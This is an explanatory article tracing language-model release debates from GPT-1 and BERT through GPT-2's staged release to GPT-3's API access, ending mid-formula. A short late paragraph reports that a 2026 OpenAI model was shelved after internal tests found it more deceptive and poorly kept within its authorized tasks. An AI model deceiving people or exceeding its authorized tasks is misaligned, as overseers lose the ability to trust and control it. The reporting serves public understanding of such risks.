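# From GPT-2 to ChatGPT: how public release changed the debate over language-model risk

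## From models that label text to models that write it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from what comes before it. Researchers have built such programs for decades, mainly as components of speech recognition and translation systems. Between 2019 and 2023, language models went from research tools, which specialists mostly adapted to sort text into categories, to products that wrote text for anyone who asked. OpenAI, an American AI laboratory, released the best-known ones: GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. These releases added to a long argument over who should have access to such models and what harm would follow if everyone did.

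A model that picks a label from a list can share nearly all of its parts with a model that writes freely, yet the two can fail in very different ways.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word such as "film" usually has a token of its own, while a rare word breaks up into several. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, designed this vocabulary so that the model could assign a probability to any string of characters. For a text of n tokens, the model computes that probability as a product:

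p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to n

Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and ∏ means "multiply them together". Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.5 after "The film was", and gives a full stop a probability of 0.4 after "The film was good". The probability that the text continues with "good" and a full stop is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The formula is elementary probability theory and holds for any sequence. It is useful because it lets a program that only estimates the next token both score a finished text and write a new one. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

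The language models discussed here compute these probabilities with a transformer, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and replaces the token's vector with the weighted sum of the values. In "The film that my brothers hated was", the vector for "was" can therefore take in information from "film" directly, however many words stand between them. A model that writes text also needs a mask, which blocks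 attention to later positions so that the model cannot use the tokens it is being trained to predict. After the last layer, each vector is converted into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Because a transformer processes all positions of a training text at once, rather than one after another as earlier recurrent networks did, it became practical to train on far more text.

Training begins with pretraining. The parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, start out random. The training program runs text through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model, now usually called GPT-1, on more than 7,000 unpublished books, which took a month on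 eight graphics processors. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sentences that people have marked as positive or negative.

### From probabilities to text

A pretrained model produces probabilities, and a developer or user must choose how to turn them into words, a step called sampling. The table below shows invented probabilities for a simplified case in which only four tokens could follow "The film was".

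| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 50% | 68% | 38% | 62.5% |
| long | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37.5% |
| odd | 15% | 6% | 21% | 0% |
| green | 5% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

Temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. It divides the model's raw scores by a number t before they become probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 0.5 this squares each probability, so "good" gets 0.25 out of a total of 0.365, or 68%, and "green" falls almost to zero. At t = 2 the differences shrink. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so with k = 2 "good" gets 0.5 out of 0.8, or 62.5%.

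*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that always taking the most probable continuation does not produce the best text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for a highly probable continuation produced the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. Drawing from the full list of probabilities produced an incoherent passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros", because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a text. Holtzman and colleagues proposed sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the set in the table would be "good", "long" and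 "odd".

A model that writes text is inconvenient to test because it can give different answers to the same prompt, the text a user supplies for it to continue. Its typical behavior also shifts with settings the user may control.

### What researchers did with the models in 2018

In 2018 researchers mainly wanted pretrained models as a starting point for other tasks, and few were interested in having them write. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) presented GPT-1 in June, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented Google's alternative in October. Both teams pretrained one model on general text and then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, such as judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). Fine-tuning took little computation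 compared with pretraining. Devlin and colleagues reported that it took at most an hour on one of Google's specialized processors for any result in their paper.

Researchers compared such models on GLUE, a benchmark assembled from nine existing tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). In eight of the tasks, the model chooses one of two or three labels, and in the ninth it rates the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Teams uploaded their models' answers to a website, which scored them, partly against private labels, and ranked the teams by average score. GPT-1 scored 72.8 and BERT 80.5, compared with 68.9 for the best earlier system.

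By the standards of 2018, BERT was stronger than GPT-1, but its design was less suited to writing text, which hardly mattered at the time. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 used only the words to the left. Context from both sides helps a model judge a finished sentence, and even a BERT of about GPT-1's size did better on GLUE, although its training text also included Wikipedia. When a model writes, however, it has only the words to the left, because the later ones don't exist yet. Devlin and colleagues noted in a footnote that the left-to-right version of the transformer is the one that can generate text.

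GPT-1 could already generate text, since it was pretrained on the next-token prediction described above. But OpenAI presented it mainly as a base for discriminative tasks, which require telling categories apart. The datasets in its main results all call for a choice among given answers or for a similarity score. OpenAI published the model, and the announcement listed drawbacks: the computing cost, the gaps and biases in what a model can learn from text, and unreliable behavior on unusual inputs. It did not mention that somebody might use the model to write spam or propaganda. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a much larger model of the same type, and listed possible malicious uses, including fake news articles and spam, while allowing for "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

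### One film review, three methods

The difference between labelling and writing is easiest to see in a single task. One of the GLUE datasets contains sentences from film reviews, about 67,000 of them for training, and people have marked each sentence as positive or negative. One sentence praises the "layered richness of the imagery" in a film and calls the labor behind it astonishing. A program has to recognize that this is praise.

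The traditional method is to train a classifier on the marked sentences alone. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of labels. Here, it turns the sentence into numbers and returns two probabilities, one for each label. It can learn about English only from those 67,000 sentences, in which many words appear only a few times. Radford and colleagues trained a transformer of the GPT-1 design this way, without pretraining, and it labelled 84.0% of the test sentences correctly.

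With GPT-1, the developer starts from the pretrained model instead. Given a sentence, the model's last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers at the final token. Fine-tuning adds one small layer, a 768-by-2 grid of numbers, that converts this vector into probabilities for "positive" and "negative". Training then adjusts the new layer and all the old parameters in about three passes through the marked sentences. Accuracy rises to 91.3%. That was below the existing record of 93.2%, but the same pretrained model also did well on many unrelated tasks.

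An earlier OpenAI project suggests why predicting words in novels can help a program judge film reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a model that learned to generate reviews. Its internal numbers proved unusually good at separating favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. Whether a reviewer liked the product affects what the reviewer will write next, so that information helps a model predict the text. The advantage did not extend to two other datasets, which concerned subjectivity and the polarity of opinions.

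The remaining method needs no labelled sentences. Radford and colleagues took the pretrained GPT-1, without fine-tuning, and added the word "very" to the end of each review sentence. They then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This gave the right label about 80% of the time, only a few percentage points below the transformer trained on the labelled sentences.

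The trick works as a classifier only because the researchers ignored every token except those two. Without that restriction, the model might continue with "very moving" or "very long" and then write a second review, a plot summary or an insult to the director. The fine-tuned GPT-1 can no longer write such text, because its new layer returns only two numbers.

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues described the shift from labeling text to writing it in terms of probability. A system for a single task estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task). Since people can describe a task in ordinary words, the task can be part of the text, and the user can decide what the model is for. OpenAI later made models respond to such requests more reliably, first by using larger models and placing examples in the prompt, and then by training models on human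 ratings of their answers.

### How the risks differ

Classifiers, like text generators, carry risks. A mislabelled film review harms nobody, but the same kind of program has done serious damage elsewhere. COMPAS, an algorithm used in US criminal courts, scored how likely defendants were to reoffend within two years. The news organization ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly marked 45% of Black defendants as likely to do so, compared with 24% of white defendants. Face recognition, which police forces use to identify suspects, has failed far more often on dark skin than on light skin. In hiring, a wrong label can deny an applicant an interview. In content moderation, it can remove an innocent post or leave a threat in place, and a large platform makes millions of these decisions.

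Investigators could measure the COMPAS errors because a classifier's possible outputs are known in advance, and one can often establish later which output would have been right. Usually an institution, such as a court, an employer or a bank, also acts on the label and can be held responsible for it. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) explains how American law makes use of this. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer whose screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women may have to justify the difference, even if the tool doesn't use gender as an input. The employer must give the tool up if a less discriminatory one would serve the same business purpose. The decisions can be counted, but *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points out that the choice of fairness measure still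 depends on the context and on the values of the people involved.

When a model writes free text, it is often unclear what to count. A summary can be accurate and still omit the one fact that mattered, and a request for advice has many good answers and many more bad ones. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experimental assistant that was asked to say something offensive. It instead listed offences by other AI systems, including IBM's Watson, and got the details wrong. A tester prepared for insults would not have been checking for such factual errors. Ganguli and colleagues also found that the share of rude or disrespectful text rose steadily with the size of their models.

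The maker of a generator also cannot know what people will do with it. This was already partly true of BERT, which anyone could download, but a BERT user had to collect labelled examples for one task, and the resulting model performed only that task. The makers of the game AI Dungeon likewise fine-tuned GPT-3 for one purpose, fantasy role-play, but players found that they could steer it to any topic, which in effect gave them general access to the underlying model.

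In a further experiment, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked them to predict whether each would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this use, and the researchers themselves opposed it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS. When the descriptions included race, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS, although its false positive rate was lower than that of COMPAS for both groups. The researchers warned that the data contain errors and are of little use for understanding real courtrooms. They argued that a biased ability to do a harmful task had appeared as the models grew, and that people would find it only if they thought to test for it.

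Testing before release is therefore harder, and random sampling makes it harder still. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that developers cannot easily trace an output back to a choice of training data or design when the same input can lead to different outputs. Zollo and colleagues showed that changing the sampling settings, which users can often do, may change how a model treats different groups. They also showed that a model can perform equally well for every group on a standard test and still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates. *Position* (2026) adds that a model may also be unfair in what it refuses to write. It argues that findings about bias in generators do not accumulate, partly because they depend so heavily on the prompts and settings each team uses.

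The older risks remain. An employer who has GPT-4 read résumés and choose whom to interview is using a generator as a classifier, and Zollo and colleagues conclude that the doctrine of disparate impact applies to it as to any other screening tool. The law is less useful when someone uses the same model to write a thousand false product reviews, because there is no hiring decision or loan to examine. A developer cannot test for every such use in advance, but it can decide who receives the model and in what form, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in February 2019.

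## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It first published only the smallest of four versions, then released the other three one at a time over the next nine months. The delay started an argument among AI researchers about when, if ever, a laboratory should withhold a model.

### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 had nearly the same design as GPT-1, but its largest version was more than ten times as large, with 1.5 billion parameters. It had 48 layers, four times as many as GPT-1, and could take in 1,024 tokens of preceding text instead of 512. Radford and colleagues took the training text from the web. They found that a general crawl contained too much gibberish, so they collected only pages that someone had linked to on Reddit, a discussion site, and that had earned at least three points from other users. After they removed duplicates and Wikipedia,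 about 8 million pages remained, or 40 gigabytes of text.

The researchers tested whether the model could do other tasks "zero-shot", meaning without further training. As OpenAI had done with GPT-1 and the film reviews, they wrote each task as a text for the model to continue. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article. To get a translation, they listed a few English sentences with their French translations and left the last translation blank.

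| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the last word of a passage | 63% correct | 59% for the best earlier system, over 95% for people |
| Answer questions about a passage | 55 points | 89 for people |
| Summarize a news article | 21.4 points | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random, 32.8 for the best system |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 points | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
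| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% correct | 30% to 50% for systems that look answers up |

(The points measure how far the model's words overlap with a human answer, on scales up to 100.)

GPT-2 did best at plain prediction, which is what OpenAI had trained it for. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which follows from the token probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

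A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6 on the last-word test, which uses passages that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. It set records on seven of eight language-modeling datasets, in some cases beating models trained on text from the same source as the test. Its results on other tasks were mostly poor. Its summaries confused details such as how many cars were in a crash, and Radford and colleagues called its zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice. Its French was weak, but even that surprised them, because they had filtered out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

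GPT-2's writing was erratic. OpenAI estimated that it produced a reasonable sample about half the time on topics that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and did worse on technical ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. In the news story about English-speaking unicorns that OpenAI showcased, the animals have a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next. Still, GPT-2 often stayed on topic for a page, which earlier models could rarely do.

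### The announcement and the headlines

OpenAI published the smallest model, a technical paper and the code for generating samples, but withheld the larger models, the training text and the training code. In its announcement, OpenAI named four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would let them do so with little effort.

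OpenAI did not expect to keep the technique secret, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. In a further reason quoted in BetaNews' *Fake news*, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said that nobody could list a model's abilities in advance and that many people outside OpenAI were better at imagining malicious uses.

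The phrase "too dangerous to release" spread through headlines but does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed it to OpenAI the next day, as did Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) added "may be" but put the phrase in quotation marks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not known this particular model to be dangerous but had not been sure it was safe, and that their concern was with text generators in general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the headline overwrought.

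So the press reported an admission of uncertainty as a finding. But OpenAI had in fact withheld a model because of what people might do with it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) still attributes the phrase to OpenAI.

### Would publicity have been the better defense?

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for full release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Restricting access is the only protection against a virus, because knowing about it does not keep anyone healthy. A doctored photograph loses most of its power once people know that photographs can be faked. Stalin had rivals erased from official pictures after their execution, when few viewers suspected that this was possible. Zhang argued that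 Photoshop had done society little harm in thirty years because everybody knows about it. He concluded that OpenAI should make GPT-2 as widely known and available as it could.

Zhang also thought that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse. This part of the case weakened after publication, when Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang added a correction conceding that the raw output was much closer to the hand-picked stories.

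Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that text differs from photography. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, and they tell each other nearly everything else in words too, so they cannot simply learn to distrust text. Zelikman worried less about fake news articles than about astroturfing, the faking of public support. When someone flooded an American consultation on net neutrality with false comments, the near-identical wording revealed the fraud. GPT-2 could have made every comment different, and its trouble with longer texts would hardly have mattered because comments are short. Zelikman considered several defenses, including verified accounts and small circles of trusted contacts, and found that each would make the internet less open.

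Others doubted that easily generated text would change much. The Harvard scholar Yochai Benkler, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019), argued that the most damaging false stories work by stirring up existing hatreds. If so, a propagandist's main difficulty is finding a story that people want to believe, and a text generator offers limited help with that. Benkler's objection applies much more to political disinformation than to spam or fake product reviews, which depend mostly on volume.

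### Who pays for withholding?

The other objections concerned harm to researchers. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said in remarks reported by VentureBeat that the policy would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious groups, who could work from OpenAI's paper. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, research scientists at OpenAI, answered that they had not been confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones.

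The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, criticized how OpenAI had withheld the model, without saying whether it should have done so. OpenAI had let journalists, but not academics, try the full model, and had published a list of risks without assessing how likely or serious they were. The EFF also rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer, waits for a repair and then publishes. Nobody could repair society's exposure to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The EFF feared that other private laboratories would take the episode as permission to publish less, and asked OpenAI to give at least academics full access.

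Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, accepted the security comparison but drew the opposite lesson. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he noted that security researchers condemn "zero-day" disclosures, which reveal a flaw before anyone can prepare, and said he did not want AI researchers to treat such disclosures as normal.

Howard also estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. GPT-1 had needed eight graphics processors for a month, so a model ten times as large would need about 80. A rented server with eight of them cost $7.34 an hour, or roughly $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000. Howard doubled the figure to $100,000 to allow for failed attempts. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay that, but a student or small charity trying to detect the interference could not. Withholding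 the model therefore gained a few months of warning, but it kept the tool from defenders for longer than from the most dangerous attackers. Howard said he did not know which mattered more.

### How long the delay lasted

Both sides expected others to reproduce GPT-2 quickly. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a plan to publish a copy and dropped it after talking with other researchers. Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show how feasible it was to reproduce GPT-2.

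The delay lasted about six months, somewhat longer than Howard's "couple of months". Technical difficulty explains only part of this, since several groups had a working copy and did not release it. OpenAI's decision seems to have worked partly because others followed its example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of their own news generator, Grover, and the AI company Hugging Face withheld one of its GPT-2-based models. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told reporters that a staged release was not very useful for work so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

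### The charge of publicity-seeking

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt. The critics had some evidence, since OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo so that their stories all appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that reporters had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. The Next Web, which collected these complaints, added that OpenAI had put news of one model and a general discussion of ethics in the same email, and that the confused headlines were predictable.

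None of this shows for certain what OpenAI's motives were. In its announcement, OpenAI listed the model's failures and admitted doubt about the decision, which a publicist would probably have left out. It also spent much of the year on studies that attracted far less attention. But a laboratory can profit from publicity even when the risk is real. The charge returned in 2026, when John Thickstun cited GPT-2 as a precedent in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* and argued that investors take warnings about danger as a sign of power.

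OpenAI monitored online forums where people had previously organized disinformation and harassment, and found some of them discussing how to misuse GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the release, attributed this interest to the media coverage. The interest had declined by mid-May.

### Four releases

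OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in May 2019, when it published the second model. The February announcement contained no release schedule. OpenAI later corrected its parameter counts, so the same models appear with two different sets of counts.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters as first stated | Corrected figure | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, sampling code |
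| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | First version of the full report, a model-sharing contract |
| November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | A detector for GPT-2 text, updated report |

At each step OpenAI asked how easily people could write coherent text with the next model, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether anyone had misused the last one. In May it judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 345-million-parameter version. It also began sharing the larger models with outside researchers under a non-commercial contract, which met part of the EFF's demand. Of the four institutions that took part, the University of Oregon studied bias, the University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied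 the misuse that had worried OpenAI most.

### Do readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people find GPT-2's news stories credible. In their first experiment, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs, and a person picked the best results, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. Solaiman and colleagues give slightly different figures of 66% for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% for the two larger models, the latter statistically similar to the figure for real articles.

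A person had selected these texts, so they showed GPT-2 at its best. In October, Kreps and McCain tested its ordinary output. Each model generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar debris without human help. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

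The average was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Only the increase from the 355-million to the 774-million model was statistically significant. If the conversion was linear, 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of almost 3 out of 4. But the full model produced more of the very convincing stories, with 19 of its 200 readers giving it top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million model.

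The readers' comments are at least as informative as the scores. One person noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others praised stories as well researched, and some who spotted errors or missing sources explained them away because the plot seemed plausible. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written the text. This was eight months after the headlines about GPT-2, and it counts against Zhang's hope that awareness would spread and protect people. But the survey did not ask directly about machine authorship, and it measured whether readers found a story credible, not whether it changed their minds.

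### Propaganda and detection

To examine what a committed group could do with GPT-2, researchers at Middlebury's center on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on texts from one ideology: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources and mostly kept to their positions. There were lapses, for example when the model adopted an argument that a right-wing text had quoted in order to refute it. The experiment showed that such a generator was possible, but not whether any extremist group wanted one or would recruit more people with it.

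Fine-tuning also made the texts harder to detect. The Middlebury team ran them through the detector built into Grover, and it missed most of them. But it almost never mislabelled human writing, so the researchers argued that a network of accounts would warrant suspicion if even one or two percent of its texts were flagged.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) had given advocates of release one of their better arguments. It introduced Grover, a model that could write a full news article from a headline. Readers trusted Grover's articles more than disinformation written by people. The best other detectors could tell its articles from real news with 73% accuracy, while Grover itself reached 92%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders need access to strong generators.

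OpenAI, however, trained RoBERTa to distinguish GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. Like BERT, RoBERTa is not designed to generate text. The detector still recognized text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, and did better than a GPT-2 of the same size trained for the same job. A defender could therefore build a detector from a large sample of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May, and did not strictly need the generator.

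An accuracy of 95% is less useful than it sounds. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It correctly flags 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so only about one flagged post in six is machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy the share would be about nine in ten, and OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need at least that accuracy. The 95% figure also came from long passages. Accuracy reached 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many of the comments Zelikman was worried about. A detector trained on text from one sampling method could do no better than guessing on text from another.

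### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019. It was more willing to do so because, based on the Cornell scores, the full model seemed only slightly more convincing than the one already public. People had also found good uses for the smaller models, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar. Other organizations had meanwhile released larger models, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

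Comparing each model with the previous one is reasonable when the previous one is already public, because withholding the new model can prevent only the harm it would add. But a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. The credibility score rose by 0.84 points from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one, more than four times the difference OpenAI cited in November.

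OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues explain this finding by sorting potential attackers into three groups: curious people with little skill, programmers able to build a spam tool, and well-funded organizations such as intelligence services. The first two groups tend to talk in public, and OpenAI's monitoring found discussion of spam and phishing but no working code. Those who discussed misuse showed little understanding of the technology. The third group does not plan its operations on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not track such organizations. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

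A model similar to the full GPT-2 had been public only since August, when Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, so no one could tell from the absence of misuse by November what people would do with such models in the longer run. Nor could anyone tell whether the delay had prevented anything, because there would have been no misuse either if the model was harmless or if the precaution had worked. The months after November were a better test, and no disaster followed.

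### What others took from it

GPT-2 became a standard example in discussions of how to publish AI research. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described the delay in its release as an attempt to gain time for testing and for society to adjust. The paper proposed that an independent board decide who receives early access, since researchers chosen by the developer may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) placed staged release among several options between full secrecy and full openness, and cited Stable Diffusion as an example of how it can fail. Stability AI first offered the image generator only through its own servers, but somebody leaked the model weights 12 days later.

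In March 2025, OpenAI reinterpreted its handling of GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment* (OpenAI, 2025). It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, preparing for the jump required practice in treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and favored iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from their use.

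Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left OpenAI, objected publicly. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Brundage as saying that "none" of the caution rested on an expectation of sudden progress. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and Brundage considered this to be iterative deployment already. Brundage feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof, letting companies dismiss any concern as alarmist and keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

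The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage. They discuss spam, impersonation and disinformation, and don't cite a sudden jump in AI as a reason for caution. OpenAI is right in its later account that it saw the release partly as practice, since it said in the announcement that its safety concerns would probably grow and that the field needed to work out rules for publication. But this doesn't show that OpenAI expected a sudden jump, because a company can also practice for gradual progress. Brundage's account does make the events look more orderly than they were, since OpenAI had not announced a series of releases in February.

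The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed that GPT-2 did no harm but defended OpenAI's caution, because nobody knew the outcome beforehand and a developer cannot take back model weights once it publishes them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if something goes wrong, so it can learn from experience more safely.

### Withholding returns in 2026

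In April 2026 Anthropic, a company founded by Clark and other former OpenAI employees, announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public because it was skilled at breaking into software. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others, so they could repair their systems first. This resembled responsible disclosure much more closely than the release of GPT-2 had, because it involved flaws that could be reported to manufacturers and fixed.

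Anthropic's evidence also differed from OpenAI's in 2019, which consisted of some convincing samples and a list of things people might do with them. Anthropic had specific flaws in widely used programs. According to The Decoder, the model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

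The restriction was short. On June 9, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI had no comparable option with GPT-2, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) adds that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI was now concerned about the model's own behavior, whereas with GPT-2 it had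 worried about what users would do with a text generator that followed their instructions. The evidence about Astra came from internal tests, which outsiders could not check the way a programmer can check a reported bug.

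## GPT-3 and access through a paid API

OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in May 2020 and opened it to its first customers in June. Anyone could download GPT-2, but GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers. Customers sent text and got back the model's continuation. This was free during a trial period, and OpenAI later charged a fee. OpenAI could see what customers sent and could cut off their access.

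### A model a hundred times larger

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of nearly the same design as GPT-2, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the full GPT-2 and twice as many layers. It could take in 2,048 tokens of text, compared with GPT-2's 1,024.

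Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI had avoided such crawls for GPT-2. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize pages similar to GPT-2's training text and kept mainly those that scored well. This cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for GPT-2. They added Wikipedia, two collections of books and an enlarged version of the GPT-2 text. Training repeated Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered crawl.

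A short formula gives the approximate amount of computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

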